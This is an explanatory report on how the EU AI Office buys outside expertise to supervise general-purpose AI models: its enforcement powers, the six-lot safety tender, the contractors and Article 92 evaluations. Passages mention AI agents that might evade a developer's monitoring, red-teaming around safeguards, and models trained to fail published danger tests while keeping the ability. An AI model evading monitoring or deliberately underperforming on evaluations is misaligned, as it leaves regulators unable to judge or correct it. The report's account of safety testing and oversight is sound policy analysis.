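# Research procurement and scientific advice at the EU AI Office

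## Why does the AI Office need outside experts?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It opened in 2024 and is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. It is not a separate legal entity, and references to it in the Act mean the Commission. The office depends on people it does not employ for much of its technical work. Some work for organisations that hold Commission contracts, some sit on a scientific panel, and others can test a particular model on the Commission's behalf. It is unclear how much of this help will remain usable once a contract or term of office ends.

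*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. This last task is the office's central job. If the Commission cannot judge a model, no national regulator will do it instead.

### Which models, and which risks

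A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. In March 2026, Marcelin gave OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models in research or prototyping until they reach the market.

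Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also, among other duties, evaluate their models and assess the risks, because these models may pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm with significant effects across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

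The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Or the Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel.

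The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each completing 10^15 of these operations per second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high impact capabilities condition, or of learning that it will, and the Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified.

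A provider can easily calculate compute from its own records, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The rest of Article 51 depends on evidence about capabilities or impact, which someone has to produce. The Commission must also revise the compute threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, which again takes technical judgement.

### What the Commission can do

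Articles 89 to 93 set out how the Commission supervises the providers of these models.

- Under Article 89 the AI Office monitors whether providers comply, including whether they keep to approved codes of practice. Companies that build on someone else's model have a right to complain to it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* records.
- Article 90 provides for qualified alerts.
- Under Article 91 the Commission may request the documentation that providers must draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It may also make a request because the scientific panel has asked for one and given good reasons. The European Commission's *Article 91* page adds that wrong, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.
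- Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, either itself or through experts whom it appoints.
- Under Article 93 the Commission may require a provider to comply with its general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

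Much of the demand for testers comes from a condition in Article 93. The Commission may require measures against a systemic risk where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A regulator that evaluates badly will therefore struggle to use this power. A provider can save the Commission some work by offering commitments in a structured dialogue, which the Commission may then make binding. The article does not set the same condition for a recall, but a recall would be hard to defend without test results.

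The obligations on providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the office could ask providers for information or access to a model but could not compel them to comply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026, days before the powers began. It left Articles 51 and 89 to 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office much more to supervise. The office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. To help supervise these systems, it may appoint independent experts and auditors under a new Article 75a, a power separate from the one in Article 92.

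The same amendment entitles the office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. A recital in the explanatory preamble adds that these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither specifies a sum or a number of posts.

### The office's own staff

According to the latest official figures, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, after the news about Mythos,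 a model with strong hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic.

The remaining hundred or so staff do a wide range of jobs. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, which still gives an older total of more than 125 staff, lists six units, covering AI safety, regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life science. Because the office promotes AI as well as regulating it, its total headcount is a poor measure of how many people can test a model.

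Some of the AI Office's staff are well qualified. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two early hiring rounds.

The senior scientific posts took much longer to fill. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the safety unit had been without a head for eighteen months, since the office opened in June 2024. Delescluse, the new head, has a background of two decades in digital policy.

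The office waited even longer for a lead scientific adviser. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported that recruitment was still under way the following May. Under the advertised terms, the adviser would lead the scientific side of all the office's work on general-purpose models, with a particular focus on testing and evaluation. The European Commission announced an appointment only when enforcement began in August 2026, naming Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. His research, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, concerns the verification and control of stochastic systems, whose behaviour is partly random. That work is close to the subject of the post, but the office had designed most of its arrangements for outside help before he arrived.

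The AI Office may gain about 40 contract staff over 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission invited applications in July 2026, and its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. For the technology specialists alone, the Commission wants ten kinds of expertise, ranging from machine learning, software engineering and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to forecasting and the study of AI's social effects. One group of these specialists should know both AI and a particular danger, such as loss of control or biological weapons.

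The recital calls for permanent staff, but a first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes British and American specialists who don't also hold EU citizenship. An operations specialist's duties may include procurement and contract management, so the office will need some of its new staff to manage the help it buys.

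The Commission also has its own scientists outside the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, does research that the office can use to interpret the Act. The Commission said in a Q&A that the office would draw on a JRC project about what should count as a general-purpose model. The JRC also shares the scientific panel's secretariat with the AI Office. Its research helps define what the law covers, but testing a newly released model for dangerous abilities is a different kind of work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT on cybersecurity.

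### Why this leaves a gap in testing

Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. The work differs from one risk to the next. To learn whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, an evaluator needs chemists who can tell a workable answer from one that only sounds plausible. Cyber tests require people who can attack computer systems. Loss-of-control tests require people to design long tasks in which a model could evade its instructions, and to read closely what it did. Each kind of test also requires software and computing power, and evaluators have to update their tests as models improve.

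Forty-odd people could do some of this work, but they could hardly do all of it for every provider while also reading the providers' documentation and investigating possible infringements. Without its own tests, the office would have to rely largely on results from the companies it supervises.

The office also started late. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but has no power to enforce rules. By March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. The office had not yet appointed its head of AI safety or its lead scientific adviser, so the count is weak evidence of what it can do now. It does show that the office had far less practice than the British institute seventeen months before its powers took effect.

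Hiring is the obvious remedy, and the Centre for Future Generations argued for it in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The think tank called talent the main bottleneck and said the relevant expertise in the EU was already scarce. It noted that the British and American AI safety institutes had made recruiting people with experience at leading AI companies one of their performance targets.

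But the new recruits will come too late for the first cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The six months end in early February 2027, when few of the 40 new posts are likely to be filled. An outside organisation that already employs testers can start sooner, but the Office may lose what those testers learn when they leave.

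### How outside expertise comes in

Outside specialists reach the supervision of general-purpose models by four main routes.

- Contractors are organisations that supply the AI Office with risk models, tests, briefings or software under a public contract. The main purchase is a €9.08 million tender on systemic risks.
- Appointed experts are independent experts whom the Commission names under Article 92 to evaluate a particular model on its behalf.
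- The scientific panel has 60 independent members, who advise the AI Office and national authorities and can send qualified alerts. It is easy to confuse with the Advisory Forum, a body of 174 members from industry, civil society, academia and EU agencies that advises on the Act more broadly, technical standards included. The Commission announced the membership of both in June 2026, in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), for terms of two years.
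- External evaluators are outside organisations that a provider engages to test its own model under the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 by which providers can show that they meet the Act's rules. The provider is their client.

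## What did the €9 million tender set out to buy?

The €9.08 million tender is titled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The Commission divided the work into six lots, each with its own contract, so an organisation could bid for the cyber work, for example, without bidding for the rest.

The Commission announced the tender in April 2025. On 2 May, MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) prematurely described the procedure as open. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the office would "soon" look for contractors and that interested parties could sign up for news. The call came out on 10 July, according to licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), an entry in a Romanian database of public tenders. Bidders had until 25 August, about six and a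 half weeks during the summer holidays.

The Commission wanted to buy a service, although contractors may still do original research under such a contract. Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which mostly pays for putting digital technology to use. The EU's main research fund is Horizon Europe. The contract notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, also carries the procurement code for evaluation consultancy, although the EU has separate codes for research and development.

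The notice cites Articles 89, 92 and 93 as the enforcement powers that this service will support. The contractors' job is to help the office monitor compliance, above all by assessing the risks that models pose across the Union. A contract does not by itself make anyone an expert appointed under Article 92.

### The six lots and their budgets

Five lots each deal with one kind of systemic risk. SamuelK (2025), a procurement consultant, described them in plain terms in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

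- Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, meaning help that a model could give to someone making or using such weapons.
- Lot 2 covers cyber offence. A model might find security holes, write hacking tools or let attackers work on a larger scale.
- Lot 3 covers loss of control, where an AI system becomes too autonomous, deceptive or hard to direct.
- Lot 4 covers harmful manipulation, for example through persuasive conversation or deceptive advice.
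- Lot 5 covers sociotechnical risks such as discrimination and threats to free speech or health. Werner also counts the erosion of democratic processes among them.
- Lot 6 pays for an interface for agentic evaluations, which is software for testing models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Lot 5 is the broadest of these and probably the hardest to test. A slight bias in one answer does little damage, but the harm adds up when millions of people use the same model in schools, offices and clinics, and testing the model alone shows only part of that harm.

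SamuelK also gave a budget for each lot. The six figures add up to €9.08 million, the total that the Future of Life Institute had reported in the spring. The estimated value in the licitatia.ro entry is €9.33 million, which is €250,000 higher, with no explanation for the difference. All these figures predate the bids, so the signed contracts may be worth somewhat less or more.

Technopolis Group, the consultancy that won Lot 5, reported in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) that work began in January 2026 and would run to the end of 2028. The last column shows spending per year, assuming that the other lots also last three years.

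| Lot | Subject | Budget | Share of total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | 20% | €600,000 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | 22% | €667,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% | €600,000 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% | €400,000 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 13% | €400,000 |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | 12% | €360,000 |
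| | Total | €9.08 million | 100% | €3.03 million |

These are small sums for the amount of work. Assuming a specialist costs a contractor €150,000 a year with overheads, the whole tender pays for about 20 people, and the manipulation lot for fewer than three. Computing power and payments to test participants would reduce those numbers. Twenty specialists would still be a significant addition to an AI safety unit of forty-odd people, but they won't form a single team. Technopolis Group, for example, shares Lot 5 with four other organisations and some academics. An equal split among the five organisations would give each €80,000 a year.

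### What the five risk lots have to deliver

The European Commission gave the five risk lots the same six tasks, although their scope varies from lot to lot.

Contractors start with risk modelling. They hold several workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, which is an account of how a model's abilities could lead to harm. They also write scenarios, each describing one route to that harm, and set thresholds at which the risk becomes serious enough to need attention. This has to come before the testing because nobody can tell whether a model that answers 70 percent of a set of chemistry questions is dangerous until they have worked out what an attacker needs to know.

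Contractors then build new evaluation tools, which stay private to the Commission.

They also bring in tests that other researchers have published. The notice calls this "onboarding", and it requires deciding which step of which scenario a test is relevant to and what score would cross the threshold. Published tests cost less than new ones, and the office can compare its results with those that providers and academics report for the same test.

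A fourth task is to write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. Scores depend heavily on how the tester runs the test. A model may do much better if it gets ten attempts instead of one, can use a web browser, or has its safeguards switched off. If every tester follows the same procedure and records the same details, the office can compare two models fairly and repeat a test whose result a provider disputes. Technopolis Group plans a "technical compliance toolkit" for Lot 5, which probably includes this work.

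The office can also order more complex evaluations when it needs them, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, people try to get a model to do things it should refuse, or look for ways around its safeguards. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group succeed.

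Uplift studies come closest to answering the question a regulator cares about, but they need many participants. Suppose 30 percent of participants can complete a task without the model and 45 percent can do so with it. By the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm), a study would need about 160 people in each group to detect that gap. At an assumed €500 per person, the participants alone would cost €160,000, more than a quarter of the CBRN lot's budget for a year, so the office will not be able to order many of these studies.

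Finally, contractors regularly brief the office on new models, sources of risk, safeguards and incidents, adding to its existing monitoring. The briefings also cover new elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best performance out of a model. Better prompting or better tools can make a test result outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the announcement by the research organisation leading the winning group for Lot 1, follows this list closely and covers workshops, scenarios, thresholds, reporting procedures, red-teaming and briefings.

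### From scenario to threshold to test: an illustration

The following example shows how these tasks could fit together in the cyber lot. The scenario and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a workshop considers criminal groups with modest skills who attack hospitals for ransom. Together they make 200 attempts a year. In each attempt they have to break into one computer, take over the rest of the network from there, and then disable the backups. The experts estimate that, without AI, the attackers manage the first step 50 percent of the time, the second 5 percent and the third 60 percent. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

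0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent, which means three hospitals a year.

Most attempts fail at taking over the network, so a model's help would matter most at that step. If a model raised the success rate of this step to 10 percent and changed nothing else, the attackers would shut down six hospitals a year. At 25 percent, they would shut down fifteen. The workshop participants decide that six a year is serious enough to act on, so the threshold is a 10 percent success rate at taking over a network.

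Next, the contractor builds 50 simulated hospital networks and gives the model control of one computer in each. The model takes over nine of the networks, or 18 percent. This observed rate is well above the threshold, but with only 50 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 31 percent, and its lower end only just clears the threshold. The office could ask for more networks, or order an uplift study to find out whether people with modest skills do as well with the model's help as the model did alone.

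More simulated networks would not fix errors in the experts' estimates. If attackers break into a first computer only 25 percent of the time, they need a 20 percent success rate at the second step to reach six hospitals a year. The model's rate is 18 percent, so the same test result would then support the opposite conclusion. A provider that wanted to contest a measure under Article 93 would have good reason to start with the workshop's estimates.

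### The agentic evaluation interface

Lot 6 pays for the software that the simulated networks run on. An AI agent works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. To test one, an evaluator needs a sealed-off computer environment, a way to pass the model's actions into it, a record of every step and a method of scoring the outcome. The European Commission asked for software, support with cloud infrastructure and a methodology that would work for many benchmarks, especially complex agentic ones.

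With a shared interface, engineers could connect a new model once, and the office could then run both the cyber tests and the loss-of-control tests without building a separate set-up for each. The office could also keep using the software after the contract ends if it has engineers who can maintain it. But the Commission put all six lots out to tender at once, so the risk contractors may have to design their first tests before the interface is ready and adapt them later.

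Lot 6 has the smallest budget. Its €360,000 a year has to cover the software, the cloud support and the methodology, and long agentic tests use a lot of computing power.

### Why keep the new tests private?

The notice gives no reason for keeping the new tests private, but the most obvious one is that a provider could train its model on a published test. Companies advertising a model's abilities have a reason to inflate its scores, but when a regulator tests for dangerous abilities, the provider wants the model to look harmless. It could train the model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

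Contamination can also happen by accident, when test questions that circulate on the web end up in training data and make the model look more capable than it is. The regulator may overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, and it cannot easily tell which.

Some tests also contain dangerous information. An evaluator needs the correct answers to mark responses about biological weapons, and publishing those answers would help people who want to build such weapons.

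If the office runs a private test on a model hosted on the provider's servers, the provider may be able to read the questions in its logs. The office would then need either an agreement that bars the provider from keeping or using the questions, or a steady supply of new ones, which costs money.

Secrecy also creates problems for other people. Outside researchers can't look for wrong answers in the marking scheme or try the test on models that the office has not examined. Academics who build a test may be unable to publish it, although their careers depend on publishing. Other governments may pay for much the same test again. A provider that has to restrict its model may reasonably object if it cannot inspect the evidence.

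The Commission could reduce these drawbacks while keeping most of its current tests private. It could publish its methods and a few sample questions, share the rest with government testers elsewhere, and release old tests once it has replaced them, except where the content is hazardous. The notice contains no plan to do any of this. Without such a plan, the private tests may strengthen the office but will add little to what other researchers know.

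### Who could bid, and on what terms

SamuelK, whose company helps clients with bids, advised informally that companies, universities, research institutes and non-profits could all bid, alone or with partners. A bidder would need at least one substantial past project, and publications on AI would help. This is a practitioner's view of what wins contracts, not a statement of the Commission's rules.

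In a comment under the post, SamuelK wrote that the eligibility of bidders from outside the EU also seemed to depend on their country, but that an organisation from an ineligible country could still be a subcontractor if it passed the sanctions and exclusion checks. SamuelK relied partly on a summary by GPT, which is weak evidence for a legal rule. The outcome is at least consistent with this account, since SecureBio (2026), an American organisation, announced that it belonged to the consortium that won Lot 1.

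The notice does not include the scoring rules, which the Commission normally sets out in the tender specifications. EU financial rules allow it to award contracts based on the lowest price, the lowest cost or the best ratio of price to quality, and it usually uses the last for specialist services. The weight given to price matters because too much could favour a cheap test that misses a dangerous ability.

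The AI safety tender probably followed a similar pattern to the same department's tender for two chatbots about EU digital law, though its criteria would have been specific to its subject. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, for the chatbots, has separate exclusion criteria, selection criteria and rules for evaluating bids. Exclusion criteria bar bidders for reasons such as fraud or bankruptcy, and selection criteria check whether a bidder can do the work. Bidders could name subcontractors or rely on another organisation's capacities, and had to declare that they had no conflict of interest.

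The notice also does not specify who owns the results. Calling a test "private to the Commission" limits who may see it but does not establish who holds the copyright. Under the Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns what a contractor creates for it, while the contractor keeps ownership of anything it had already made and licenses it to the EU. The AI safety contracts may or may not use these terms.

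The difference matters most for contractors with several government clients. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the EU owns only the finished tests, SecureBio can use the methods and experience it gains from the EU work for its other clients. Stricter terms could force it to start again for each client.

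## Who won the contracts, and what are they doing?

It is clear who won some of the six lots, but not others. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won Lot 1, on CBRN risks. Technopolis Group won Lot 5, on sociotechnical risks. Three American organisations, METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, have contracts on loss of control, the subject of Lot 3. FAR.AI also has a subcontract under Lot 4, on harmful manipulation, but it is unclear who leads that lot. It is unclear who won Lot 2, on cyber offence, or Lot 6, the agentic evaluation interface.

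Most of this information comes from the contractors, who haven't said how much they will receive. Readers can check the signed amounts in two public sources. The Commission normally publishes a notice of each award on TED, the EU's online journal of public tenders, and it lists its payments to contractors in the Financial Transparency System.

### CBRN risks (Lot 1)

FAR.AI has two partners and three subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, a British research centre that will help with threat modelling; Nemesys Insights, which will advise on CBRN threats; and EquiStamp, which will build the evaluation tests and get them to run reliably. Partners in a joint bid normally share responsibility to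 the Commission for the whole contract, while a subcontractor answers to whoever hired it.

The work lasts three years and includes assessments of frontier models, so the group will run some tests as well as build them.

SecureBio has described its share of the work in the most detail. It will fit existing biological tests into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats that those tests miss. It will also check the quality of the tests, compare models with human experts, and build software to make biological evaluations quicker and more consistent. The software may overlap with Lot 6, so the two contractors will need to agree early on how their software fits together.

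One existing test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, measures whether a model can help someone whose virology experiment has gone wrong. Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2025, collected 322 questions from dozens of expert virologists. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure and an unexpected result, often with an image, and asks which of several statements are true. The model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and none of the false ones. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so guessing rarely works.

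The questions concentrate on practical knowledge that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. This matters because a novice can easily find a published protocol but may not know why the cells keep dying. Götting and colleagues gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them search the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

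These scores make the test less useful to the AI Office. If a model from early 2025 already beat most experts, the office can't use "better than an expert" as its threshold for concern about a new model, because every leading model would be past it. A high score also doesn't prove that a novice with the model's help could grow a virus, since the novice would still have to ask the right questions, get materials and do the work by hand. SecureBio's new tests will have to cover more of those steps. AI companies have also run the Virology Capabilities Test on their own models, so they have already seen its questions.

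The group looks stronger on biological weapons than on chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. SecureBio is a full partner with an established test, whereas the only member with named expertise in the other three areas is Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, though other members may have their own specialists. Chemical and nuclear tests need different experts from biological ones, and the same budget has to pay for them all.

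### Loss of control (Lot 3)

The Commission awarded the loss-of-control work in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, which drew on EU procurement records. The newspaper described contracts with METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to build tools that will help officials judge the risk from powerful models. These could be three separate contracts, but the organisations probably share one, since the Commission planned one contract for each lot. It is unclear which of them leads.

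METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR confirms that it has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office and describes the work as support for the office's "approach and technical methods". That description sounds more like advice on how to test than a promise to test every new model. Most of METR's income comes from donations, and the contract provides a small part.

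METR is best known for measuring the "time horizon" of AI agents. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then run an agent on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and k determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. A hypothetical agent with a time horizon of four hours and a k of 1 would complete 89 percent of half-hour tasks but only 11 percent of 32-hour tasks.

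A measure like this could help the office set a threshold. Suppose experts at a workshop decide that, to get around a company's monitoring, an agent would need to be able to do tasks that take a security engineer two days. The office could then test models more closely when their time horizon approaches two days. The method gets more expensive as models improve, because METR has to find longer tasks and pay people to do them.

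The time horizon also measures only what an agent can do, and an agent that could evade its developer's controls might never try to. METR has more recently studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. The office needs both kinds of evidence, but METR has not announced which methods it will use under the contract.

The other two organisations are EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI. EquiStamp probably does similar engineering here to its work on Lot 1. The AI Office was already a client of Epoch AI before these awards. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* lists services that include designing benchmarks, briefing clients on technical subjects and answering their queries within 24 hours. These would suit the regular briefings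 that every risk lot must provide, although Epoch AI's exact role is not public.

### Harmful manipulation (Lot 4)

FAR.AI will do red-teaming for this lot and has relevant experience. In 2025, Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI published a test in which one AI model tries to persuade another, playing a user, of claims. Some are harmless and others are dangerous, such as that the user should join a terrorist group. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the first made a real attempt to persuade.

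This kind of test needs no human participants, so it is cheap and avoids the ethical problem of exposing people to terrorist propaganda. But it measures only whether a model will try to change someone's mind. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether it succeeds, so the lot needs another contractor with that experience.

Transluce, an American non-profit research laboratory, gave a presentation to the signatories of the Code of Practice in March 2026. It is unclear whether Transluce has a contract with the Commission under this lot or any other, and it wouldn't have needed one to give the presentation.

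### Sociotechnical risks (Lot 5)

Technopolis Group, whose work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, has four named collaborators:

- TNO, the Dutch national organisation for applied research
- Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias and other problems
- WIK-Consult, a German consultancy on telecoms and digital regulation
- Spark, probably the legal and policy consultancy of that name.

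Academics from Leiden University and the University of Oxford are also taking part. Technopolis Group has not said which of these are full partners and which are subcontractors.

The group's planned work follows the tasks the tender set for every risk lot. Technopolis Group knows the rules well because it helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

Algorithm Audit's past work suggests what it could add to ordinary model testing. In 2024 it examined how the Dutch student finance agency chose which students to investigate for suspected grant fraud, and found that the agency had selected students with a non-European migration background much more often than others. The selection rules didn't mention ethnicity, so Algorithm Audit could find this only with data about the people the rules had affected.

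Similar studies of a general-purpose model would be much harder. The student finance agency used one procedure for one purpose and had records of the results. A general-purpose model may be part of thousands of products, and the companies that sell them hold most of the data. The tender pays for the researchers but does not by itself give them access to this data. The group may have to rely on simulated users and sample tasks, at least at first.

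### Cyber offence and the agentic interface (Lots 2 and 6)

The contractors' names are missing for these two lots, which account for about a third of the tender's budget. Without the names, nobody outside the Commission can check whether the cyber contractor has experience attacking real networks, or whether it also sells security services to the companies whose models it will test.

The winner of Lot 6 can build on Inspect, a free software framework from the UK AI Security Institute that already does much of what the interface is meant to do. Many evaluators use it. If the new interface can run tests written for Inspect, the office will be able to add other people's tests quickly. With a completely separate system, engineers would have to rewrite each one.

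The European Commission has also announced that it will issue a call to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" that covers cybersecurity, and expects it to start work in 2027. It would support the AI Office's regulatory work, so its testers may do some of the same work as the Lot 2 contractor.

### What kinds of organisation won?

The table lists the thirteen organisations with an identified role, leaving out the two universities, whose academics take part as individual experts.

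| Organisation | Based in | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | United States | Non-profit | Leads Lot 1, subcontractor on Lot 4 |
| SecureBio | United States | Non-profit | Partner on Lot 1 |
| SaferAI | France | Non-profit | Partner on Lot 1 |
| GovAI | United Kingdom | Non-profit | Subcontractor on Lot 1 |
| Nemesys Insights | United States | Company | Subcontractor on Lot 1 |
| EquiStamp | United States | Company | Subcontractor on Lot 1, unclear role on loss of control |
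| METR | United States | Non-profit | Unclear role on loss of control |
| Epoch AI | United States | Non-profit | Unclear role on loss of control |
| Technopolis Group | Several European countries | Consultancy | Apparent lead of Lot 5 |
| TNO | Netherlands | Public research organisation | Lot 5 |
| Algorithm Audit | Netherlands | Non-profit | Lot 5 |
| WIK-Consult | Germany | Consultancy | Lot 5 |
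| Spark | Europe | Consultancy | Lot 5 |

The winners differ sharply between lots. Of the eight organisations working on CBRN risks or loss of control, six are American, one is British, and only SaferAI is from the EU. Most are non-profits that specialise in the safety of advanced AI. Lot 5 went to a European group, mainly consultancies and research bodies with long experience of public policy, and is the only lot with any known university involvement. The winners of Lots 2 and 6 could change this pattern, and a count of organisations doesn't show how they divide the money.

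The most likely explanation is where the specialists work. Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities is a new field that developed mainly around AI companies and donors in the United States and Britain. European regulators, and the consultancies that advise them, have worked on discrimination and threats to free speech for much longer.

Procurement also lets the AI Office use specialists it cannot hire because they are not EU citizens. But much of the experience from these contracts will build up outside the EU. The Commission seems to see this as a problem, since it described the planned evaluation capacity as a way to "foster homegrown expertise".

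Two organisations, FAR.AI and EquiStamp, appear in more than one lot. This could save the office money. If the same engineers build the tests for CBRN risks and loss of control, they can use the same file formats and record results in the same way. But a staffing problem at EquiStamp, for example, could delay both lots.

Several contractors also work for other governments. SecureBio has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR receives funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The British government also hired SaferAI to review that institute's risk methods. It held no competition, on the grounds that for technical reasons no other supplier could do the work, according to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website. Governments that use the same few suppliers can compare their results more easily, but if a supplier overlooks a danger, all of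 its clients may overlook it too.

### Have the contractors published anything?

Nearly a year after work began, no results from any of the six lots appear to be public. This is partly deliberate, because the new tests are private. But the Commission could publish at least some of the risk models, thresholds and reporting templates, so providers would know how it intends to judge their models.

The Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026, which covers who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses the Code's wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. The report probably did not come from these contracts, because the publication record lists DG CONNECT as the only author and the tender's tasks do not include this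 sort of legal interpretation.

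## How can outside experts test a model on the Commission's behalf?

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model and can require the provider to give access to it. A contractor that builds tests for the AI Office has no right of its own to access anyone's model, so some tests from the €9.08 million tender will be of little use unless the Commission uses these powers.

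The practical rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### When can the Commission evaluate a model?

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation.

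- The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It may investigate systemic risks from a model in that class, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

To check compliance, the office has to ask for information before it asks for the model. Article 92 doesn't require this when the office is investigating a systemic risk, so it could move faster after a serious incident. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state.

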